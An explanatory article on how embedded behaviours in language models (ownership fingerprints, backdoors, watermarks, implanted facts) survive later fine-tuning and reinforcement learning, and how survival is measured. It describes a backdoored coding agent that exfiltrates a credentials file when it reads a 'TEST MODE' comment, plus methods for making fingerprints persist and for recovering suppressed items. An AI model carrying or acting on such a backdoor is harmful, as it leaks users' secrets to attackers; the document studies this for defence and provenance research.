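# How many fine-tuned behaviours survive when a language model is trained again

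## What are embedded items, and what happens to them when a model is trained again?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. Developers first set the weights in pre-training, a long round of training on general text. Further training, called fine-tuning, then turns the model into a chat assistant, a coding agent or a tool for one company's documents.

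Fine-tuning can also be used to give a model an *embedded item*, which is one specific, deliberately chosen behaviour, such as giving a secret answer to a secret question. Many developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who has the weights can train the model again. The embedded item may then work as before, work some of the time, or not work at all. The outcome matters both to a company that hopes to recognise its own model inside a competitor's product and to a developer who has downloaded a stranger's model and wants any hidden behaviour in it gone.

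### What fine-tuning does to the weights

The trainer defines a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on the training material, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss. The trainer then adjusts each weight in that direction, by a small amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate, and may repeat this step thousands of times. The main training methods differ in the loss they use and in which weights they change.

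*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model on example prompts paired with example answers. It raises the probability of those answers, token by token, regardless of who wrote them. In full fine-tuning, every weight in the model can change.

*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, is an alternative that needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). The model replaces a d × k weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is small. A square matrix of side 12,288, as in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-2 addition to it has about 49,000. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. After training, the trainer can add BA to W₀ and distribute ordinary-looking weights.

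Until the added weights are merged into the original ones, the original weights stay unchanged and keep everything trained into them. But the model computes with the sum of the two, so it may no longer show the embedded behaviour.

LoRA tends to disturb earlier abilities less than full fine-tuning does, though not always by much. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on programming instructions and then tested their other abilities. The models scored 0.509 after LoRA at rank 64 and 0.414 after full fine-tuning. In mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 caused nearly as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, so running both at the same rate is not a fair comparison.

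*Reinforcement learning* (RL) has no example answers. The model writes its own, a scoring procedure grades them (by checking the result of a sum, say), and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\beta}[\log \pi(y|x)]$$

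$$\mathcal{L}_{RL} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}[A(x,y)\log \pi(y|x)]$$

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to that answer. In SFT the answers come from an outside source, π_β. In RL they come from the model itself, and the factor A compares an answer's reward with that of other answers to the same prompt, so it can be negative. Thinking Machines estimated that RL provides roughly one bit of information per attempt, which for answers thousands of tokens long is about a thousand times less per token than SFT provides.

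RL also seems to leave far more of the weights unchanged than SFT does. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported that RL changes only 5 to 30 percent of them. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the count on newer models with a more careful test and found that 36 to 92 percent of stored weights stayed the same under RL, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent under SFT.

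Rounding accounts for a good part of this. Models usually run on a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) showed that nearly every weight receives a nonzero gradient in RL, but that a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight's own size is lost to rounding. A weight of 0.02 must move by roughly 0.00008 before the running model changes, and a typical RL step moves it by about 0.000003. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which about 25 steps in the same direction must add up before the change reaches the running model. SFT typically uses larger learning rates, so more of its changes survive rounding.

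When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL, most of the weights that had seemed unchanged did change. They do not attribute the whole pattern to rounding, because separate RL runs from the same starting model also changed the same regions of the network more often than chance would predict. Still, the number of unchanged weights is a poor guide to what a model has kept. Shenfeld and colleagues found that neither the size nor the sparsity of weight changes consistently tracked forgetting.

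### Four kinds of embedded item

A *fingerprint* is a secret prompt, called a key, and the response that the owner has trained the model to give. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, used keys such as a long jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese and random tokens followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The response was ハリネズミ, Japanese for "hedgehog". Ordinary users will not type the key by accident, and an unrelated model is unlikely to give that response to it.

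Publishers of open models plant fingerprints so that they can recognise models derived from their own. A licence may forbid commercial use, for example, but a user can fine-tune the model, offer it through a web service and claim it as their own. Even if the user published the weights, comparing them with the original's would not reliably show where the model came from. Xu and colleagues measured the distance between the weights of Llama 2 and those of other models, and found that one model derived from Llama 2 was further away (189) than Amber, an unrelated model (145).

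A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, built one into coding agents, which are models that read files and run commands. If the agent reads a code comment containing the words "TEST MODE", it issues a command that would send a file of credentials to an attacker's server. Without the comment, it works normally. In this scenario, the attacker supplies a model for others to build on and later has to get the comment into a file that the finished agent will read.

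A *statistical watermark* is a bias spread across a model's output rather than tied to a particular prompt or answer. In the common "red-green" design, a secret key and the last few tokens determine how the vocabulary is split into red and green parts before each new token, and the green tokens are made slightly more likely. Readers do not notice, but someone with the key can test whether a text has more green tokens than expected by chance. At first, the program that draws tokens from the model applied this bias. That does not work for models with open weights, because anyone who runs the model can leave that program out. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) introduced a way to train the bias into the model itself, by having it imitate a watermarked teacher model.

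Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, confined the bias to one domain, so that their model watermarks the French it writes but not its other text. To check whether a suspect service uses the model, the owner asks it many questions in French and pools the replies. The watermark serves as a fingerprint, but the model doesn't have to memorise a fixed answer.

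An *implanted fact* is an invented statement that the model has absorbed from documents treating it as true. For *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) invented Heritage Pie, an Argentine dish containing pheasant, okra and papaya. A copyright holder can add pages about the pie to a collection of real texts. If a model later rates Argentina as a more likely origin for the pie than France or Japan, it has probably trained on that collection. The person who plants the fact only writes the documents, and somebody else trains the model on them.

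Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a model on tens of thousands of synthetic documents so that it would treat 450°F rather than 350°F as the normal temperature for baking a cake. They wanted to know whether developers could, as a safety measure, control what an AI system treats as true, and whether a model changed this way does more than repeat the claims it was trained on.

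### Why a fingerprint is a backdoor

A fingerprint pair and a backdoor are the same construction, used for different purposes. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) gives a definition that covers both. Each input in a set T, called the trigger set, is assigned a wrong label. A model has the backdoor if it errs on at most a small fraction ε of ordinary inputs outside T and fails to give the assigned wrong label on at most a fraction ε of T. If T contains secret prompts and the wrong labels are secret responses, the definition describes a fingerprint.

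The training is also similar. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, insert fingerprints by minimising the sum of −log p(response | key) over all key-response pairs, which is the SFT loss with those pairs as examples. They mix in ordinary text to keep the model's other behaviour steady. Zhan and colleagues train the model to output the malicious command when an input contains the trigger, and the normal reply when the same input doesn't.

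So an experiment on how long backdoors last is also evidence about fingerprints, and a method that removes backdoors may also remove fingerprints. The exact figures don't carry over, because a fingerprint key is usually a whole prompt that the owner will send again word for word, whereas the coding agent's trigger has to work in files and conversations that nobody had seen when the attacker trained the model.

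The idea of using a backdoor as a watermark comes from image recognition. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017) described an extra loss term that pushes a network's weights into a secret statistical pattern, which the owner can read only with access to the weights. *BadNets* (2017) demonstrated a hostile use of backdoors with a road-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they had a special sticker on them. The backdoor could persist after retraining for another task.

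Adi and colleagues combined the two lines of work. They gave each of 100 abstract images a random label, such as "automobile", and trained a classifier to reproduce all 100 labels. An unmarked classifier with ten possible labels matched 7 percent of them. An owner could therefore check a suspect model by running these images, called the trigger set, through it, without access to its internals. The owner also had to publish a cryptographic commitment beforehand, which fixed the trigger set without revealing it, so that nobody could invent one later.

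Other researchers applied the method to language models, at first mostly to text classifiers. Some of those schemes required the owner to know what task the user would fine-tune the model for. Xu and colleagues removed that requirement and worked with models that generate text. Their ten pairs, mixed with some ordinary instructions, made at most 60 training examples, and a 13-billion-parameter model learned them within a minute on one graphics processor. Nasery and colleagues have since put 24,576 fingerprints into a single model.

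### How training on something else weakens an item

A neural network uses the same weights for different things it has learned, such as the hedgehog, French grammar and long division, so changing them for one can alter the others.

Training on new data can change an old association even in a single layer. Suppose the layer turns an input vector x into the output Wx. One training step on a new example x_new changes W by η·e·x_newᵀ, where η is the learning rate and e is the desired correction to the output. The output for the old secret key, x_key, then shifts by η·e·(x_new·x_key), even though the key was not in the new data. The shift is zero only if the dot product of the two input vectors is zero. Real models stack many layers with more complicated functions between them, but old and new items still share weights. Each shift can help or hurt the old association, and their combined effect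 depends on the item and the new data.

In the large-scale version, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, a model loses earlier abilities as it learns a new task. To study this, Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, under dozens of settings, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Where SFT and RL did equally well on the new task, the RL models had kept more of their earlier abilities.

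The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the *new* task had moved from those of the original model. The researchers measured this shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71 percent in the language models. RL keeps the divergence small because it can only reinforce answers that the model already produces sometimes. In the image experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when the researchers chose correct answers that were as close as possible to the original model's usual answers.

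RL may also do less damage to embedded items, but these experiments didn't test that. They tracked broad skills that pre-training had supported with vast amounts of text. A fingerprint or a backdoor is one narrow association learned in a short burst of training, so how well it survives RL has to be measured separately.

### Who is training, and what they know

The same item can face three different situations. In *ordinary retraining*, somebody who does not know about the item trains the model further for their own purposes, without trying to remove anything. This is common practice. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Cursor, a programming tools company, which built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5 through continued pre-training, a short round of SFT and large-scale RL. The person who planted the item normally does not know the new training data, so they cannot prepare for it specifically.

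In *blind removal*, the trainer wants to remove embedded items but does not know what they are. The trainer may still know that a mark exists and which published method produced it. Adi and colleagues defined the security of their scheme against such an attacker, who has the model and the marking algorithm but not the trigger set. The attacker succeeds only if the mark fails its check, the model stays about as accurate as before, and the work takes far less time than training a new model. Without the accuracy and time conditions, the problem is trivial, since setting every weight to zero also removes the mark.

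In *informed removal*, the trainer knows some or all of the items and can train directly against them. Fingerprint owners may reveal an item themselves, because they have to send the key to a suspect service to check it. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume, as a worst case, that a fingerprint is public once its owner has tested it. The service's operator can also block that prompt instead of retraining, which defeats the check but leaves the item in the weights.

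How much one exposed item reveals about the others depends on how the set was designed. Adi and colleagues drew images and labels at random, so that seeing part of the trigger set would reveal nothing about the rest. Most of the ten pairs used by Xu and colleagues share a single response, so anyone who learns one of these pairs also knows the response in the others.

With backdoors, by contrast, the person attempting removal is usually defending a system. A developer who distrusts a downloaded model but doesn't know the trigger can attempt only blind removal, while one who has found the trigger in a log file can attempt informed removal.

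## How is the surviving fraction measured?

The *surviving fraction* is the share of embedded items that still work after later training. Many papers call it persistence. A researcher measures it in five steps:

1. Train M items into a model, for example 1,024 secret keys with a response for each.
2. Send the model every key and record which items work.
3. Train the model again on other data.
4. Send every key again, under the same conditions as before.
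5. Count the items that still work, and divide.

Nasery and colleagues used fingerprints that each paired a 16-token key with a one-token response. They retrained the model with two passes over Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and counted a fingerprint as working if its response was the model's most probable next token after the key. They ran each main experiment three times with new fingerprints and reported the mean and standard deviation.

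The result depends on what the researcher divides by. Let bᵢ be 1 if item i works before the retraining and 0 if it doesn't, and let aᵢ be the same for the test afterwards. Then there are two possible fractions:

$$F_{all} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i \qquad\qquad F_{working} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

Suppose a developer embeds 1,000 fingerprints, of which 800 work at first and 400 still work after retraining. F_all is 40 percent (400 of 1,000) and F_working is 50 percent (400 of 800). Nasery and colleagues use F_all, which is more helpful for deciding how many fingerprints to embed because it includes in its total the 200 that never worked. F_working isolates the effect of the retraining.

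F_working counts only successes that were there at the start, so it cannot exceed 100 percent. Dividing the later count by the earlier one can give a higher figure, because later training sometimes strengthens a behaviour. One of the backdoors that Zhan and colleagues studied worked on 6 of 100 inputs before reinforcement learning and on 12 afterwards, so this division would give a surviving fraction of 200 percent.

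Some researchers test only items that worked before retraining. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Fingerprint*, built a network that reads a description of a fingerprint and generates the weight changes that embed it. They tried 300 fingerprints on each of 15 models, one fingerprint per copy, and 96 to 100 percent worked. For the retraining test, they chose ten copies of each model in which the fingerprint worked. Nine or ten of the ten kept it, so this result is F_working. The selection makes little difference here because nearly all the fingerprints worked, but it would double the figure for a method that embeds only half its items successfully.

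### Items, verdicts and inputs

The surviving fraction is a count of items, but a model owner usually wants to know whether a suspect model is theirs. Fingerprinting schemes therefore include a decision rule that turns the number of correct responses into a yes-or-no answer about the whole model.

Papers use the name "fingerprint success rate" for different measurements. Gloaguen and colleagues run the entire ownership check five times and average the five verdicts, so a rate of 0.2 means that one check in five identified the model, not that 20 percent of the keys survived. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the name for the share of keys answered correctly and reports the verdict separately. Chen and colleagues use it for the share of separately marked copies whose fingerprint passes a statistical test.

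The verdict can be 0 or 1 for much the same surviving fraction. In the version of Xu and colleagues' scheme that these later papers tested, the owner has eight keys and needs one match. Chain & Hash, a scheme that uses a cryptographic function to assign responses to ten keys, needs two. For Nasery and colleagues' scheme with 1,024 keys, Gloaguen and colleagues required

$$m \geq \sqrt{-\frac{1024}{2}\ln(0.001)} + \frac{1024}{3} \approx 400.8$$

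which means 401 matches. The threshold is so high because that scheme draws each response from three fairly plausible candidates, and the rule allows for an unmarked model that happens to match a third of them.

| Scheme | Keys | Matches needed | Keys surviving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 8 | 1 | 2 (25%) | 1 |
| Chain & Hash | 10 | 2 | 3 (30%) | 1 |
| Nasery and colleagues | 1,024 | 401 | 307 (30%) | 0 |

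So a model can lose most of its fingerprint and still get a verdict of 1. Sun and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter model carrying Xu and colleagues' fingerprint and fine-tuned it on Dolly, another public instruction set. Only one of the eight keys still worked afterwards, but the verdict was still "detected". A model can also get a verdict of 0 while hundreds of items still work. How many matches an owner should require depends on the risk of accusing the wrong person, which is a separate question from how much the model has kept.

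For backdoors, researchers usually report the *attack success rate*, which concerns a single item tried on many inputs. Zhan and colleagues define it as

$$ASR(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_\delta) = a^*]\big]$$

where x_δ is an input x with the trigger added, a* is the target behaviour, and the expression in brackets is 1 when the model π produces it. They took 100 partly completed coding tasks, added the trigger to each, let the agent continue once, and counted how often it issued the malicious command. A rate of 20 percent after SFT doesn't mean that a fifth of some set of backdoors survived. There was one backdoor, and it worked in a fifth of the situations tried.

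The rate depends on the situations tested, including where the trigger appears in the task. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 20 percent when the trigger appeared at a random point and 2 percent when it appeared at the earliest possible point.

### Choices that change the count

The tester has to choose a decoding method, which turns the model's probabilities into text. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable next token. *Sampling* draws the token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up.

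Suppose the model gives a secret one-token response a probability of 40 percent and another token 45 percent. Greedy decoding never produces the response, because it always picks the most likely token. Sampling produces it in 40 percent of attempts, and the probability of getting it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4 percent. If the response has a probability of 60 percent instead, greedy decoding always produces it, while a single sample misses it 40 percent of the time.

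Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, propose a measure for repeated attempts. They work on *unlearning*, which is training meant to make a model forget particular material, and their measure is the expected score of the best answer among k samples. When answers are simply right or wrong, the tester can draw n samples, count the c right ones, and estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

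$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If a model gives 4 right answers in 200 samples, its estimated chance of giving at least one right answer is 2 percent in one attempt and 79 percent in 64 attempts. A survival figure obtained by sampling therefore means little without the number of attempts.

In their main experiments, Nasery and colleagues check one token. When Gloaguen and colleagues adapted that scheme to chat models, they trained whole replies, some a paragraph long, and required an exact match, so one altered word counts as a lost item.

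Chen and colleagues call exact matching "overly stringent". They sample 100 replies to a prompt with the trigger and 100 to a prompt without it, and score how closely each reply's wording resembles the target. They count the fingerprint as working if a t-test finds a difference between the two groups at p < 0.05. This can be very lenient. If the trigger produced the exact target in only 4 of 100 replies, and every other reply had a similarity of zero, the fingerprint would still pass, with p at about 0.04. Around one in twenty fingerprints with no effect would also pass. The method is reasonable for showing that a trigger still has some influence, but it doesn't measure how likely the trigger is to produce the target response.

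Most deployed models receive standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's input. Nasery and colleagues found that 99.2 percent of 1,024 fingerprints worked on a bare prompt, but 55.1 percent worked when they wrapped the key in additional instructions, without retraining the model in between. When they included various system prompts in the original fingerprint training, 98.5 percent worked with the additional instructions.

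The system prompt can also change the verdict. When Gloaguen and colleagues told models to acknowledge the user's question before answering it, this instruction alone changed the verdict on Nasery and colleagues' scheme from 1 to 0 on two of their three models. A researcher who tests without a system prompt before retraining and with one afterwards will mistake losses caused by the prompt for effects of the retraining.

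### Controls

A correct response is evidence of survival only if the model would not have given it anyway. The simplest check is to send the same keys to an *unmarked model*, preferably one that has been through the same retraining, since a model could learn some of the responses from the new data.

Chance matches matter most for fingerprints with natural-sounding responses. Nasery and colleagues chose responses that were not the original model's top answer, so that model would produce none of them under greedy decoding. But it gave them an average probability of 0.014, so with one sample per key it would match about 14 of 1,024 by chance.

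The control also needs the same number of attempts as the model being tested. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked models that had supposedly unlearned a news story what number had replaced 666 on a Polish bus route. Greedy decoding gave irrelevant text, but at least one of 64 samples contained the right answer, 669. The same was true of a comparison model labelled "Retrain", which in unlearning research usually means a model trained without the material in question. 669 is fairly easy to guess as a replacement for 666, especially in 64 attempts.

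For backdoors, the tester also needs *clean inputs*, which are the same inputs without the trigger. An agent that sends off the credentials file no matter what it reads would have an attack success rate of 100 percent, even though its behaviour no longer depends on a trigger. Zhan and colleagues therefore report a false triggering rate, the share of clean inputs that produce the command. It was 99 percent in one variant they built, but stayed at 0 in 100 throughout reinforcement learning in their main experiments.

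Finally, the tester should run an ordinary benchmark at every stage, because a badly damaged model loses its fingerprints too. Zhan and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter model on 300 software repair tasks. It solved 4.3 percent of them just after the backdoor was inserted, 6.7 percent after SFT and 9.0 percent after reinforcement learning. Because the model improved, general damage is a poor explanation for the drop in attack success from 100 to 20 percent.

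The comparison should start with the model before any behaviour was embedded. In the same study, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of the 300 tasks when clean and only 20 after the backdoor was added. A comparison that started with the backdoored model would have missed most of the damage.

### How much can be read into 20 out of 100?

The 100 inputs in a test are a sample of all the inputs the tester might have used. If 20 succeed, the exact binomial method gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 13 to 29 percent for the success rate across all those inputs. An increase from 7 to 8 successes in 100, which Zhan and colleagues saw in one model after reinforcement learning, is not evidence that the underlying success rate changed.

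If a test produces no successes in 100 independent trials, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 2.95 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. For a true rate p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p is 2.95 percent. A coding agent with this result could still issue the malicious command on 29 of every 1,000 triggered inputs.

Sun and colleagues did this calculation for false matches on three unmarked models, each of which had 0 in 100. Pooling the results into 0 in 300 would have lowered the limit to about 1 percent, but they declined to do so because pooling assumes that all three models have the same underlying rate.

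Small tests give much less precise estimates. Chen and colleagues found ten out of ten for most of their models, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 69 percent. Two surviving keys out of eight give an interval from 3 to 65 percent, which is probably too narrow because it is calculated as if the keys were independent. The eight keys share one response, so they are likely to fail together. Sun and colleagues tested the scheme 60 times on marked models under changes such as pruning, new system prompts and compression to fewer bits. In 55 of those tests, either all eight keys worked or none did, though this is partly because some of the changes were harmless and others drastic.

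If a researcher sends all 1,024 keys to a model and uses greedy decoding, the count is exact for that model and those keys. The interval refers to uncertainty about the next model, with other keys or another training run, and only repeating the whole experiment reduces that uncertainty. Running 1,000 triggered inputs through one trained agent would measure that agent's attack success rate precisely but would not show how much the rate varies between training runs. The rate can also vary within a run. Zhan and colleagues saw it rise and fall during SFT, so the figure at the last step depends somewhat on when they stopped training.

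### Fading that the count misses

Each item is scored as either surviving or lost, but the probability of the trained response changes gradually. Under greedy decoding, a one-token response whose probability falls from 99 to 51 percent still counts as intact. A further fall to 49 percent involves hardly any change in the model, but the item now counts as lost if another token is more likely.

Longer responses make the gap wider. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

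$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If a response has ten tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 90 percent, greedy decoding reproduces the response every time, while a single sample reproduces it 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). A tester who uses greedy decoding would not notice a change until another token became more likely than one of the original ten.

The average of −log p(y | x) over the items is worth recording as well as the count, because it can reveal differences between items that all pass the first test. This is the same loss that the embedding training reduced, and it rises as the items weaken. Nasery and colleagues found that the fingerprints their model later forgot already had a higher loss than the others straight after embedding. Zhan and colleagues also use the loss, separately from the attack success rate, to analyse how training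 affects a backdoor.

The average loss can't replace a count of surviving behaviours. It can rise because a few behaviours were lost or because all of them weakened slightly, and it doesn't show whether the model will produce a given response. Calculating it also requires the model's probabilities. Someone who holds the weights has these, but an owner who can only query a competitor's service may get back just text, and would have to estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times.

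A verdict based on a statistical watermark can also stay the same while the watermark fades. Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned their watermarked models on French conversations, the domain that carried the watermark, and the signal in each reply became weaker. But the verdict stayed at 1 because they pooled 1,000 replies.

### Erased or only suppressed

When an item stops working, training may have *erased* it, leaving nothing in the weights that would help to bring the response back. Or the item may be *suppressed*, meaning that the association is still in the weights but no longer appears in the ordinary output. Nasery and colleagues' system-prompt experiment is a clear case of suppression, because close to half the fingerprints stopped working although the weights had not changed.

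Most of the methods for telling the two apart come from research on unlearning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* lists several ways of recovering supposedly forgotten material, as that 2026 paper describes them:

- Sampling instead of greedy decoding may bring up answers that are no longer the most probable.
- Repeating the key words of a question may help if training has only made the model pay less attention to them.
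- Storing the weights at lower precision may undo the unlearning, if the changes it made were too small to survive the rounding.

Sometimes only the first token of an answer is suppressed. Reisizadeh and colleagues observed that once sampling had produced the first token of a forgotten answer, the model often generated the rest with high confidence. Greedy decoding never produced these answers because it always selected a different first token.

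Another approach is to look inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder on the internal activations at each layer of models that had undergone unlearning, and found that the decoder could reconstruct much of the sensitive material. The unlearning methods had mainly made the final stage of the model insensitive to the information, rather than removing it from earlier layers. A decoder can also learn the material from its own training, so this test needs a control model that never contained it.

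These studies concern facts and passages of text, and fingerprint pairs may behave differently, but the test results can be interpreted in the same way. If a procedure recovers an item from the retrained model but fails on an unmarked model, the item was only suppressed. An item that no method has recovered so far may still be present, because another method might recover it.

For an owner who can only send prompts to a suspect service, a suppressed fingerprint is no more useful than an erased one, because it never reaches the output. A developer who wants to remove a backdoor needs it erased, because a different prompt, a different decoding setting or a little more training might bring a suppressed one back.

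## How many fingerprints survive ordinary fine-tuning?

Most fingerprinting schemes put between one and ten pairs into a model, so they can measure survival only in coarse steps. With ten pairs, each one that stops working lowers the surviving fraction by ten percentage points. Nasery and colleagues inserted 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and report that the model stayed as useful as before. When they inserted 8,192 and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions, more than 60 percent still worked.

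Much of that result comes from the way they choose the secret responses.

### Perinucleus sampling

If a response is the obvious continuation of its key, unmarked models will give it too, and it proves nothing. If it is a random word, the model has to learn something that conflicts with what it knows about the language, which takes a larger change to the weights. *Perinucleus sampling*, the method that Nasery and colleagues introduced, looks for a response between these extremes. The key is natural text, and the owner chooses the one-token response in three steps:

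1. Give the key to the unmarked model and read off the probability of every possible next token.
2. Go down the list from the most probable token until the probabilities add up to a threshold t, which the researchers set at 0.8. The tokens passed so far are called the nucleus.
3. Take the next k tokens on the list, with k = 3, and pick one of them at random.

Suppose a key ends with "The language most people speak in Germany is", and the model gives these probabilities (invented for this example):

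| Next token | Probability | Running total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.70 | 0.70 | in the nucleus |
| called | 0.07 | 0.77 | in the nucleus |
| the | 0.05 | 0.82 | in the nucleus |
| Deutsch | 0.04 | 0.86 | candidate |
| High | 0.03 | 0.89 | candidate |
| not | 0.02 | 0.91 | candidate |
| all others | 0.09 | 1.00 | too unlikely |

The running total passes 0.8 at the third token, so the candidates are "Deutsch", "High" and "not". If the random pick is "Deutsch", the owner trains the model to answer this key with "Deutsch" instead of "German". The answer makes sense, but the unmarked model would rarely give it.

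The advantage over a random word follows from the tokens' starting probabilities. A language model computes a score for every token, and a token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, so the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. For "German" and "Deutsch", the difference is ln(0.70/0.04), or about 2.9, and training has to close that gap before "Deutsch" becomes the top answer. A token picked at random from Llama-3.1's roughly 128,000 might start with a probability of one in ten million, which would make the gap ln(0.70/0.0000001), or about 15.8.

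The threshold also limits how often an unmarked model gives the right response by chance. Everything outside the nucleus has a combined probability of at most 0.2, so a random choice among three candidates has an average probability of at most 0.2/3, or 6.7 percent. The measured average was 1.4 percent.

These calculations assume that the probabilities come from the model that will carry the fingerprint. A token just outside one model's nucleus could be anywhere in another model's ranking.

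### Protecting the model's other abilities

A model needs some training to learn even a plausible response, and teaching it thousands of them could damage it. Nasery and colleagues limit the damage with two *regularisers*, which are additions to the training that discourage unwanted changes.

The first is weight averaging. It mixes the weights that the fingerprint training produces, θ_new, with the original ones, θ₀:

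$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{new} + \lambda\,\theta_0$$

λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each weight moves back toward its original value. With λ = 0.25, a weight that training has moved from 0.0200 to 0.0204 becomes 0.0203.

An owner who repeats the averaging after every training step also limits how far any weight can move. If each step pushes a weight by the same amount s, the weight settles at a distance of s(1 − λ)/λ from its starting point, which is 3s for λ = 0.25. A penalty on the squared distance between the new and old weights would have much the same effect.

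The second regulariser is data mixing, which adds ordinary text to the fingerprint pairs. Without it, the model could learn the pair above by making "Deutsch" more likely after any mention of Germany, which would lower the fingerprint loss but damage much of the model's normal writing. If the training data also contains ordinary sentences in which "German" is the right word, this shortcut raises the total loss, so the model tends to learn a change more specific to the key.

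### What survived two passes over Alpaca

After inserting the fingerprints, the researchers fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a dataset of about 52,000 examples, for two epochs (complete passes through the data) at a learning rate of 0.00001.

With 1,024 fingerprints, the results depended heavily on the choice of response and on the regularisers. For comparison, the researchers also paired natural keys with random responses:

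| Type of response | Survival with both regularisers | Survival without regularisers |
|---|---|---|
| Perinucleus | 77% (about 790 fingerprints) | 97.1% (about 994) |
| Random token | 8.9% (about 91) | 39.8% (about 408) |

The regularisers made the fingerprints less durable. With Perinucleus responses, they raised the number of fingerprints missing at the final test from about 30 to about 235. Both regularisers keep the model close to its old behaviour, and a fingerprint is a departure from that behaviour. The model can still learn to prefer "Deutsch" to "German" after the key, but by a smaller margin, so a smaller change from later training is enough to reverse that preference.

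Leaving out the regularisers can also damage the model's other abilities, because fingerprint training can then change weights that those abilities depend on. An owner who wants a useful model must therefore accept less durable fingerprints.

At this scale, the tradeoff seems worthwhile. Under the 401-match rule that Gloaguen and colleagues applied to this scheme, 790 surviving fingerprints are enough to identify the model, with or without the other 200 or so.

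The choice of response mattered more than the regularisers. Perinucleus fingerprints with both regularisers survived almost twice as often as random-response fingerprints with neither. When both kinds had the regularisers, perinucleus fingerprints survived more than eight times as often. Both kinds used natural text as keys, so natural wording in the key is not enough to make a fingerprint last.

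### Why more fingerprints leave more survivors

The surviving fraction falls as the owner inserts more fingerprints, but the number of survivors goes up. If M is the number inserted and F(M) is the fraction that survives, the number of survivors is

$$S(M) = M \cdot F(M)$$

The number of surviving fingerprints grows with the total number, M, as long as the fraction that survives shrinks by a smaller factor than M grows. When M grows eightfold, from 1,024 to 8,192, the fraction falls by about a fifth, from 77 percent to a little over 60. The number of survivors therefore rises from about 790 to more than 4,900, which is far more than the 1,024 that would remain if every fingerprint in the smaller set survived.

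The additional fingerprints survived almost as often as the first ones. Adding 7,168 fingerprints increased the number of survivors by more than 4,100, or at least 57 percent of the number added.

The fraction probably falls because the pairs compete for the same weights. Each new pair is another association for the model to store, while the regularisers still limit how far the weights can move. The model therefore learns the average pair less firmly, and later training removes it more easily.

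An owner cannot raise the percentage of fingerprints that survive by inserting more of them, but can raise the number of keys that still work. The headline figure of 24,576 is the number of fingerprints inserted, before any further training.

### What changes the surviving fraction

The amount of later training matters, though less than one might expect. When Nasery and colleagues varied the number of Alpaca examples, survival declined roughly with the logarithm of that number:

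$$F(n) \approx a - b \log_2 n$$

Here n is the number of examples, and a and b are constants. Each doubling of the data lowers the surviving fraction by about b percentage points, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples removes about as many fingerprints as going from 26,000 to 52,000. A user who has already trained on a large dataset would have to multiply its size, rather than add a little more, to remove many of the remaining fingerprints. The formula describes only the range tested, since it would give a negative fraction for large enough n.

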